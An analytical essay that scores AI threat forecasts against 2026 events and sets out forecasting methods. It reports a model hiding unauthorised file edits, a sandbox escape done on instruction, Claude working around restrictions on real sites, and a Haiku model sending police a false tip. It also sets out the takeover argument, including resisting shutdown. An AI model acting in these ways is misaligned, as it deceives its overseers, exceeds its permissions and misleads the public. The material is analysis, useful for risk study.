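"What 2026 Looks Like," a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, treated propaganda as the main danger. In its scenario, by 2024 "Massive models are being fine-tuned to persuade/propagandize." Russia and other states use language models to produce far more online propaganda at low cost, and political campaigns train models on whatever shifts opinion in polls. By 2026 in the scenario, the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. People mostly stay in one territory and adopt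 its opinions.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". Some people did move to social networks that suited their politics, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but not because of AI. He had expected technology companies to keep favouring one side in their moderation, but many stopped. Collier added that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many political questions, and that developers have found this hard to change.

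OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that combined ChatGPT with older methods. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

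Kokotajlo was therefore right that Russia would be one of the actors and that it would use language models. He was wrong about the method, at least in these cases, because he expected large volumes of cheap, automated persuasion, while the more successful parts of the campaigns relied on forged documents, invented reporters and real employees. A government that had bought software to detect AI-written comments would have caught those comments, which hardly anyone read, and missed the more successful parts.

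The magnitude of the bots' effect is less certain. OpenAI can only ban people who use its own products, and an operator who runs an open model on a private computer would not appear in its report. Kokotajlo now has "huge error bars" on the effect, and thinks it could be negligible or as large as he feared. Few people besides the bots' operators know the actual effect. Epoch AI's survey included a possible measure, whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, but the company removed the category that April, so nobody could settle the question.

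Kokotajlo had predicted separate internets. One reader of Collier's interview argued that the prediction had come true after all, because chatbots flatter their users and recommendation systems shape what people see. These may be real harms, but they are different from what Kokotajlo described.

### Hacking and cryptography

*AI 2027* did much better on hacking. In its section on late 2025, it wrote that training OpenBrain's model to write code and use the web would "also make it a good hacker". By February 2027 in the scenario, the model's successor is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies of it at once.

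In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, previously unknown to software makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. FutureSearch quotes Anthropic's explanation that these abilities came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The scenario described the same route, so it was right about the form of the ability as well as its rough scale. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had underestimated hacking scores by 20 percentage points. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny.

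The scenario was less accurate about what the company would do next. In it, OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous model secret from almost everyone outside the company and the government. Anthropic described what Mythos could do, then gave about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access for defensive use.

The restriction on access to Mythos makes it hard to judge the forecast of harm. If few serious attacks follow, the danger may have been exaggerated, or defenders may have fixed the worst flaws in time. The head of the Anthropic team that tested Mythos expected competitors to have similar models within six to eighteen months, so the restriction could only delay wider access. For now, the evidence better supports *AI 2027*'s forecast of the ability than its forecast of the damage.

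Neither of Kokotajlo's accounts of the years up to 2026 included a threat to cryptography itself. The hackers in *AI 2027* break into servers and exploit flaws in software. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and told the American government first. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

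This pathway differs from the one in the scenario. A company can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it. The omission is probably related to the forecasts about mathematics. Cryptography depends on hard mathematical problems, so someone who expected AI to take decades to solve a famous open problem had little reason to worry that it would soon find new cryptographic weaknesses.

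### Models that work around restrictions

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay treats disobedient models as a fairly minor problem, at least up to 2026. In its scenario for 2024, models make "dumb mistakes" and sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but so obviously that developers soon notice and correct it. One chatbot, rewarded for long conversations, starts stalling to keep people talking. In the scenario for 2025, researchers set traps to see whether models will behave treacherously, and the results are so confusing that people can find support for almost any conclusion. Kokotajlo and Collier agree that researchers did run such tests in 2025 and then argued about the results.

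*AI 2027* is more pessimistic. To get better ratings, its early models hide evidence that they failed at a task, though only in rigged demonstrations. In January 2027 a safety team finds that the latest model could, if it escaped, "hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection" and pursue its own goals. *AI 2027* notes that this finding shows only that the model could do this, not whether it would want to.

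FutureSearch describes two tests of Mythos that partly resemble the scenario. In one, researchers put the model in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. It combined four vulnerabilities, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Because the model was following instructions, this test is evidence only of ability. In the other, Mythos found a way to edit files it was not supposed to change, then hid the changes from the file history without being told to. That is closer to the danger in the scenario, although FutureSearch notes that Mythos had not shown it could survive and copy itself outside the company.

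The incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026 were more ordinary. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

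Neither threat model fully matched these incidents. The 2021 essay was right that most misbehaviour would be clumsy, but wrong that developers would quickly notice it. Detecting and reporting the false tip took about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". *AI 2027* was right that models would get past restrictions, but it focused on the most advanced model and on the possibility of escape. The model here was a Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, and it did not need to escape because the evaluation had given it internet access. A company that monitored only its most capable system for signs of escape would have missed this incident.

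Nobody knows yet how common such incidents are. Anthropic investigated its own models and chose to publish the results, but a company that didn't investigate would have no incidents to report.

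## When magnitude can be foreseen without form

Neither of Kokotajlo's threat models included a small AI model sending the police a false tip. Some people who worry about AI would reply that such details hardly matter, because they can predict the outcome without knowing how it will come about. Some claims of the form "it will happen, though I can't say how" are sound, even though they are easy to dismiss as evasions. An actuary with records of 100,000 customers aged 60 can predict fairly closely how many will die next year without knowing which ones will die or how.

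The actuary can do this because insurers have recorded deaths for centuries and most customers die independently of one another. Technology forecasts usually have weaker support. To test one, a reader can first look for a measurable outcome and a date, as with any forecast. The reader can then ask why the outcome should be easier to predict than the route, and check whether that reason fails in the way such reasons usually do.

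| Reason for confidence | What to ask for | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many means could achieve the same end | A list of the means, and what they have in common | They all need something that doesn't work |
| A measured trend has continued through several devices | The data, and the curve fitted to them | The trend bends |
| Many people want the result | Who would pay for it, and who would try to stop it | The demand never comes |

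### Many means to one end

In the 1780s James Watt wanted his steam engines to turn wheels, which called for a crank, but someone else had patented its use in steam engines. Watt devised a set of gears that did the same job, and gave them up when the patent expired. Gilfillan tells this story in the study of patents for Congress. Someone who knew how much mill owners wanted an engine that could turn machinery might have predicted that they would get one, without knowing whether it would use a crank or gears.

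Gilfillan calls the idea behind this the principle of equivalent invention. Once technology brings a goal within reach, several people usually pursue it at about the same time, some by the same method and some by different methods that would also work. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) describes Gilfillan as a sociologist who thought inventions evolve through many small changes, and who wrote a master's thesis called "Successful Social Prophecy in the Past".

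Gilfillan applied similar reasoning to research laboratories. An inventor hired to solve one problem may solve another instead, or fail completely. A company that employs several hundred inventors for years can still count on getting something useful, so its gains become "predictable in value if not fully in nature".

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose five teams are trying to store summer electricity for the winter, each by a different method with a 15 per cent chance of success. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

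1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 = 0.56.

Anyone who bets on a single method will probably lose, but it is more likely than not that one of the five will succeed.

The managers of the American atomic bomb project acted on this reasoning. In May 1942 a committee considering four ways to make the explosive material couldn't identify a clear front-runner, according to the Nuclear Museum, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. The project later added a fifth. Engineers dropped the centrifuge but used the other four methods. Three of them enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the fourth, the reactor, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. A well-informed forecaster in 1942 might have expected the project to get its material somehow, but would hardly have guessed that engineers would run three rival processes one after another.

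Sponsors don't always pay for several attempts. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to fund several approaches at once when it wanted a large advance, when the best approach was unclear, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Lenfle (2011), in *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, describes the alternative, which is to learn by trial and error. A forecaster should therefore count the routes that somebody is likely to fund, which may be far fewer than engineers can imagine.

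People often cite simultaneous discoveries, such as Newton's and Leibniz's separate work on calculus, as evidence that inventions are bound to happen. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that two or more teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Gilfillan estimated that 91 per cent of inventions are duplicated. He multiplied the shares of ideas that get past the patent attorney (a third), the Patent Office (57 per cent) and the courts (48 per cent), which leaves 9 per cent, and counted the rest as duplicates. He should have used 52 per cent for the courts, since by his own account they throw out 48 per cent of litigated patents, but the correction changes the result by less than one percentage point. The estimate is still far too high, because it counts every rejected idea as a duplicate, though attorneys and courts also reject ideas for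 being obvious, and because it applies the courts' rate to all patents, though owners sue over only about 1 per cent of them.

More careful counts give much lower figures. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In structural biology, where teams register a protein's structure before they publish it, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved independent discovery. A 1966 survey of scientists implies about 2.5 per cent per project. Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Duplication seems to be more common for ideas that people already know will be important.

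These figures are evidence against the view that a particular idea is sure to turn up. They are weaker evidence against equivalent invention, because they count people who found the same thing, not people who reached the same goal in different ways. Watt's gears, for example, would not count as a duplicate of the crank. But nobody seems to have counted equivalent inventions across a large set of goals, so Gilfillan's principle still rests mainly on examples. Ballandonne notes that the sociologist Robert Merton, who had praised Gilfillan's work in 1936, later criticised its determinist tone and gave more weight to lucky accidents.

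### What the routes have in common

The figure of 56 per cent is too high if the five storage methods depend on one another's success, or on the same discovery. Suppose they all need a new material that has a 50 per cent chance of being invented, and that each method then has a 30 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 15 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to

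0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5) = 0.42.

The gap widens as the forecaster adds more routes.

| Number of routes | Chance of success if they are independent | Chance of success if they share a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 20 | 96% | 50% |

With a shared breakthrough, the chance can never exceed 50 per cent, however many routes there are.

The search for an HIV vaccine seems to have had a problem like this. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that one would be ready for testing in about two years. Researchers tried proteins from the virus's surface, harmless viruses that carried some of its genes, and combinations of the two. Forty years later there was still no licensed vaccine. Every approach had to deal with a virus that mutates very fast and hides inside the immune system's own cells. Covid-19 was an easier target, and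 vaccines of several designs worked within about a year.

Forecasters may also overestimate the chance of each route. If the five storage methods really have a 5 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one works is 23 per cent, even if they are independent. A forecaster who describes every route in detail is especially likely to make this mistake, given what the conjunction experiments found about detailed stories.

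### Trends that outlast devices

The falling cost of computing is the standard example of a trend that has outlasted particular machines. William Nordhaus (2007) estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did calculations by hand, depending on the measure. Over that period, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Someone in 1960 who expected calculation to keep getting much cheaper would have been right for decades, even if they never imagined a microprocessor.

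The forecaster still has to choose the right measure. Until the early 2000s, each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. Then chips began to overheat and clock speeds levelled off. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip instead, so buyers still got more computation for their money. A forecast of rising computation per dollar therefore held, but a forecast of rising clock speed failed because it assumed a particular way of making computers faster.

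To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that used such methods. They report that no method of technology forecasting is generally accepted as the best, and that success with trend extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve.

The level at which a forecaster assumes growth will stop can matter more than the data. Suppose surveys in Milltown find that 1 per cent of households had a heat pump in 2010, 2 per cent in 2012, 4 per cent in 2014 and 8 per cent in 2016. If every household will eventually have one, an S-shaped curve through these figures reaches about 60 per cent in 2024. A similar curve that levels off at 20 per cent fits the surveys almost as well, but reaches only about 19 per cent in 2024. The surveys don't show how many households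 have room for a heat pump, so the forecaster has to find out some other way.

Simple extrapolation has predicted costs fairly well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used early data on 62 technologies to predict later costs that were already known. The most accurate rule was that costs fall as total production grows, but a rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year did nearly as well. Errors grew with the length of the forecast. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because such a database includes only technologies with long price records, which failed products don't leave. Among the wider range of forecasts that Mullins scored, those based on quantitative trends were right about half the time, mostly because of one good report from NASA.

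Trends also bend, as American energy use did after 1973, and they can bend upwards. Nordhaus found that computing began to improve much faster around the Second World War, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected far too little progress. It is also risky to apply a trend from one field to another, as Kurzweil did with life expectancy.

Even an accurate trend may not be enough to predict what machines will be able to do. A forecaster who knows exactly how much computation a dollar will buy in 2043 still has to estimate how much a given task requires. For a task that no machine has done yet, that estimate can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

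### What people will pay for

Many forecasters argue that a technology is so valuable that somebody will build it. The other two arguments often depend on this one, because people try many routes, or replace a device that has reached its limits, only if somebody wants the result.

Inventors are poor judges of what others want. Gilfillan reports that 40 per cent of patented inventions were never used, though somebody had thought each one worth the trouble and expense. AT&T had strong reasons to sell the Picturephone, but few customers wanted one. Parallel research can produce several working prototypes and still fail because nobody buys them. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) reconsiders the logic of such research and treats economic success, as well as technical success, as uncertain.

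A useful sign of demand is that people already pay for something worse. Mill owners paid for waterwheels and horses before Watt's engine could turn a wheel. By contrast, hardly anyone in 1970 was paying to see the person at the other end of a telephone call.

A valuable technology can also create strong opponents, such as the people who would have lived under the flight paths of supersonic jets. A technology that threatens many jobs or another country's security will give more people a reason to stop it as it gets closer.

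### Multiplying the steps of one route

A forecaster who counts many routes to an outcome can be too confident that it will happen. The opposite mistake is to describe one route in detail, multiply the probabilities of its steps, and treat the product as the probability of the outcome.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance of developing, by 2043, artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose panel had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named ten things that have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

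| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to match one person's work | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots become widespread | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
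| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They admit that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 79 per cent each would give a combined probability of only about 10 per cent. But they say they haven't ignored other routes, since their steps are generic and don't assume a particular algorithm. They also say they adjusted the probability of each step for the success of earlier ones. For instance, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than the world does today, and to face a higher risk of war.

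The usual reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who divide an outcome into many steps tend to overlook other routes to it, avoid giving any step a probability close to 100 per cent, and adjust too little for what success at the earlier steps would imply. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance of winning it. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, and so has a better than even chance of surviving the sixth.

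This effect is easy to underestimate. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 3 per cent. Now suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90 per cent chance if it is fast and a 10 per cent chance if it is slow. Each step on its own still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is about 30 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the crudest version of the fallacy, but several of their numbers are open to the same criticism. AI may not need to learn faster than people, because a model that spent years learning a trade could then be copied a million times. If AI becomes cheap enough to run, it will probably be because it needs relatively little computation, in which case it will also need fewer new chip factories. A war in 2040 also couldn't derail the development of AI if it had already been developed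 in 2035.

Their lowest figure, for cost, depends heavily on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's abilities. If Carlsmith is right, the required hardware could be about 100,000 times cheaper than they assumed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own numbers, and predict that they will find it hard to get above 10 per cent. That is true for a reader who changes one number at a time. Raising the cost step alone from 16 to 80 per cent gives only 2 per cent. But a reader who also drops the learning step and raises the steps for robots and chip production to 90 per cent gets about 15 per cent, leaving the risks of war and regulation unchanged. These changes go together, since all of them are more likely if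 AI turns out to be easier to build than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

The paper may still be right that AGI of this kind won't arrive by 2043. Its definition is demanding, and a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't fix a boiler doesn't satisfy it. But the paper doesn't justify confidence that the chance is below 1 per cent.

A better calculation multiplies the probabilities of only the steps that every route requires, then combines the alternatives for the rest. The storage example produced 42 per cent this way. Much of the work is deciding which steps are unavoidable.

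### The takeover argument, premise by premise

AI takeover is the hardest case for this test, because the predicted outcome is enormous and has never happened. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known argument for this prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't say when, and they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

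Their argument has roughly six premises.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and will eventually succeed unless somebody stops them.
2. Engineers grow these systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the numbers to find out what it is aiming for.
3. A system trained to succeed at difficult tasks will come to act as if it wants things, because success often requires persistence and finding ways round obstacles.
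4. It won't want exactly what its developers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but gave them a taste for sugar, which they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners.
5. Whatever it wants, it will probably get more of it by using resources that people need to live. It will also have a reason to stop them from switching it off or building a rival.
6. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.

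Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods would have to work the first time on a system capable of killing everyone.

The chess comparison supports the sixth premise. A beginner playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. The beginner can still be almost certain of losing. The book includes a story about how one AI takes over, but warns that real events would be different.

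This is an argument from many means to one end. A superintelligence might use hacking, bribery, an engineered disease or something nobody has thought of, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to know which. Critics who complain only that nobody can say how it would happen are therefore attacking one of the stronger parts of the argument. But all these routes depend on premises two to five. A reader who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that those four are all true can't put the chance of this kind of takeover above 30 per cent, however many routes the AI would have.

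The fourth premise is more open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could end up with a huge variety of goals, and that very few of them would leave room for flourishing people. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticised a related argument, that AIs will probably scheme against their trainers because so many possible goals would lead them to. They pointed out that the same sort of counting would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since far more networks do that than learn the general pattern. In practice, trained networks often do learn the pattern. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can't infer much about which goal it will produce from how many are possible. It could still produce a wrong one, but near-certainty that it will is harder to defend.

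### What chess leaves out

The prediction that Stockfish will win rests on a huge number of recorded games. Chess players have ratings, and there is a formula for the score that a stronger player should expect. For a lead of 700 points, which is roughly how far the best programs are ahead of the best people, it gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) = 0.98,

or 98 points out of a possible 100. (Programs and people have separate rating lists, so the gap is approximate.) Nobody has a rating for "taking over the world", or any games to calculate one from.

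Chess also has an agreed definition of winning, and both sides start with the same pieces. An AI would start with hardly any of the world's factories, weapons or money, unless people gave it control of them. Even a very strong program can lose to a good player if it begins the game without its queen. And the beginner can't switch Stockfish off halfway through the game, whereas a company can at least try to switch off a misbehaving model.

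Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable answer to some of this. An AI could acquire resources by earning money or by persuading people to help it. They also think a smarter opponent has more room to surprise people in the real world than in chess, because people don't know all of the real world's rules. An Aztec soldier watching a Spanish ship arrive could not have guessed that the strangers had weapons that killed from a distance.

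The comparison works for an AI as far ahead of humanity as Stockfish is ahead of a beginner. It is much less informative about an AI that is only somewhat better than people at most things, when humans still control the power supply. Nobody knows how long that earlier period would last or how much developers could learn from it.

### Arguments written before language models

Yudkowsky and others at the institute developed much of their case long before ChatGPT, when people imagined advanced AI quite differently. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a machine that grants wishes. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out. A safe wish would have to include everything the person cares about, and nobody knows how to write all that down.

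In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this problem much easier. GPT-4 could read a description of an ordinary situation and judge whether most people would find the result acceptable. Developers could use such judgments to train or check other systems instead of writing out human values by hand. Barnett thought people who had treated this as a central difficulty should have become more optimistic.

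Yudkowsky and several colleagues replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficult part was making it care. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of thinking otherwise. He meant that people now had a usable model of human values before anyone had built a superintelligence, and that the older writings had made this sound very hard.

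Barnett seems right that one expected obstacle was smaller than the early writings suggested, but his critics are right that a model can represent what people want and still do something else. The exchange doesn't refute the fourth premise, but the premise has less support than it had when nobody could describe the target to a machine.

The form of AI changed a great deal between 2007 and 2023, but the predicted outcome stayed the same. This could be because the prediction rests on features that all powerful AI systems would share, or because its supporters would have reached the same conclusion about any kind of AI. To tell which, a reader needs to know what kind of AI, if any, would have reassured the supporters.

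### Testing an outcome without a mechanism

A forecast that names no mechanism gives people little to check before the deadline. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fact that everyone is still alive is as consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as with their critics'. If they are right, it would also be very dangerous to settle the question by waiting for the outcome.

People can still test the premises separately. If the third is right, models should pursue their goals more persistently as they become more capable, even when told to stop. If the fourth is right, training meant to remove an unwanted aim should often hide it or leave it in place, particularly in situations the training didn't cover. These tests are imperfect, because a capable model might behave well only when there are signs that somebody is watching. But supporters and critics could both say in advance which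 results would change how worried they are.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a warning that is easier to test because it includes a date and part of a mechanism. Forbes Australia quoted him as telling the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He did not say how this would lead to a takeover. "High" also does not specify a probability, so if November 2029 passes without a takeover, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong or the world was lucky.

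In the same month Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, because these change more slowly than the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

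Another famous proof would do little to settle the disagreement, since both sides expect AI to keep getting better at problems that a computer can mark. Open-ended work is more informative, because seizing power would require an AI to carry out long plans among people who might resist, with nobody to mark its answers. If models remain much worse at open-ended work than at problems with checkable answers, most routes to a takeover within three years face the same obstacle. If they become as good at it, and developers still can't stop them from gaming their training, Christiano's warning will be harder to dismiss, even if nobody can yet say how a takeover would happen.

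## How to build an AI threat model when the form is uncertain

People responsible for protecting others from AI must act before they know which account of the danger is right. They can still build a useful threat model if they name specific pathways to harm, estimate how much harm could come in other ways, and revise the model on fixed dates. This takes seven steps, which a hypothetical case of misuse can illustrate.

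Suppose a health trust runs Milltown's three hospitals and wants to prepare for criminals who use AI to attack its computers. It can afford one new safeguard this year.

### State the harm as something to count

The trust's planners first choose an outcome: the number of hours from 2027 to 2029 in which one of their emergency departments turns ambulances away because of a deliberate attack on computers. Judging by attacks on similar hospitals, they expect 200 hours if they change nothing.

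They deliberately leave AI out of the outcome because they may never learn whether an attacker used a language model, and the patient in the ambulance is just as badly off either way. They also leave out the method, just as someone scoring a forecast should leave the device out of its outcome.

OpenAI defines its outcome in much the same way, though for far larger harms. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These thresholds apply whatever the cause. But some harms, such as mass surveillance, may never show up as deaths or economic losses.

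### List the pathways, and leave room for others

The planners then list the ways the harm could come about and divide the 200 hours among them.

| Pathway | Share of harm | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals use AI to write convincing messages to staff, steal a password and lock the patient records | 40% | 80 |
| B. Attackers use AI to find an unknown flaw in the trust's software | 20% | 40 |
| C. Attackers disable a supplier, such as the company that does the blood tests | 15% | 30 |
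| D. Somebody hijacks an AI assistant that the trust itself uses | 10% | 20 |
| Pathways not on this list | 15% | 30 |

These shares measure the harm, not the number of incidents. Messages that try to steal passwords arrive every day and nearly all fail, while a single attack on the blood-testing company could disrupt the hospitals for weeks.

Records of past misuse are a good source of pathways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, scams and influence campaigns. But a company can report only what it noticed on its own service, so planners also have to add pathways that nobody has seen yet.

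The last row, the unlisted share, is the easiest to get wrong. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, people put only slightly more under "all other problems", which now included the missing causes. The trust's planners should therefore write down the unlisted share before they fill in the other rows, and distrust any figure for it that is close to zero.

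### Find the steps that pathways share

Next, the planners write out each pathway as a series of steps and mark the steps that appear in more than one. In pathways A and B, the attacker gets into one computer, moves to others, and locks the records and any backups within reach. An attacker who disables the blood-testing company never has to enter the trust's network, and a hijacked assistant may already have access to the records. All four pathways end with doctors and nurses trying to treat patients without a system they depend on.

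Security teams can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK's categories to sort a year of real attacks by people using AI. A standard list lets the trust compare its pathways with other hospitals' incidents even if the attackers used different tools.

If every route needs the same step, the chance that any of them succeeds is no higher than the chance of completing that step, as with the shared breakthrough in the electricity storage example. A defender can therefore concentrate on that step without knowing which route an attacker will take.

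### Sort the safeguards

The trust has two proposals, which cost the same. One is to give staff security keys, small devices that they plug into a computer to log in, so that a stolen password is useless by itself. This is a pathway-specific safeguard, because it protects against A but not against an unknown software flaw or a disabled supplier. The other is a recovery plan, in which the trust would keep copies of its records on machines with no network connection and staff would practise working without each of their main systems. This is a general safeguard, because it shortens an outage whatever its cause.

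AI companies use both specific and general safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, which address only that pathway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Operators can use it whatever the model is doing wrong, but it can't stop a model that somebody else is running.

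Governments can provide protection that doesn't depend on any one company. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that they invest in "societal resilience" to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, and that AI developers face new obligations.

A company's most general safeguard is to hold a model back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Holding a model back prevents customers from misusing it, even in ways the company didn't foresee. But it also prevents them from using it for good, and the pause does little about dangers from models the company runs internally.

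### Choose between them

Suppose the security keys would remove 80 per cent of the harm from pathway A, and the recovery plan would remove 30 per cent of all harm. If A carries a share *a* of the total, the keys are the better purchase when

0.8 × *a* > 0.3, or *a* > 0.375.

So the keys save more time than the recovery plan only if A accounts for more than 37.5 per cent of the harm. The planners estimate that it accounts for 40 per cent, in which case the keys would save 64 hours and the recovery plan 60.

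If the trust later finds the money for both, and each removes its usual proportion of whatever the other leaves, the remaining share of the harm is

(1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.476.

Together they remove about 52 per cent, or 105 of the 200 hours. This assumes that their effects multiply, which they may not. The recovery plan might help only with attacks on pathway A that the keys would have stopped anyway, which would lower the total to 50 per cent, or it might deal with exactly the ones the keys miss, which would raise it to 58 per cent. Buying both is worthwhile in either case, so the planners don't need to know much about the overlap.

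If they have money for only one, the choice depends on how far they trust the 40 per cent figure. If they think A's true share could equally well be higher or lower, the keys are still the better choice, because the expected saving depends on the average. But allowing for form errors always lowers A's share, because any harm expected from unlisted pathways has to be subtracted from the shares of the listed ones.

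Past forecasts give a rough idea of how large a share to leave for unlisted pathways. In the sample from Kahn and Wiener's list, seven items named a means and were right about magnitude. Two of the seven (29 per cent, with an interval from 8 to 64 per cent) were wrong about the means. The table shows the results when the unlisted share is set to each of these three percentages and the listed pathways keep their proportions.

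| Unlisted pathways | Pathway A | Harm removed by keys | Harm removed by recovery plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 15% (the planners' guess) | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| 29% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 64% | 17% | 14% | 30% |

The recovery plan becomes the better choice once the unlisted share passes about 20 per cent. Seven items from a 1967 list of innovations are poor evidence about attacks on hospitals, and a share of forecasts isn't the same as a share of harm. Still, the planners had no record to support their 15 per cent figure, and a fairly small increase would reverse their decision. An AI company's planners have similar reasons for caution, since neither of Kokotajlo's threat models matched the false tip that a small Claude model sent to the police.

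This argument for the recovery plan assumes that the plan works as well against unlisted pathways as against listed ones. If unlisted pathways account for 29 per cent of the harm and the plan removes only 10 per cent of that harm, its total effect falls to 24 per cent, and the keys again remove more harm than the plan. Planners should therefore be able to explain why a general safeguard would work against a pathway that nobody has described. Here they can, at least in part, because the harm they are counting arises when hospitals have to work without their systems.

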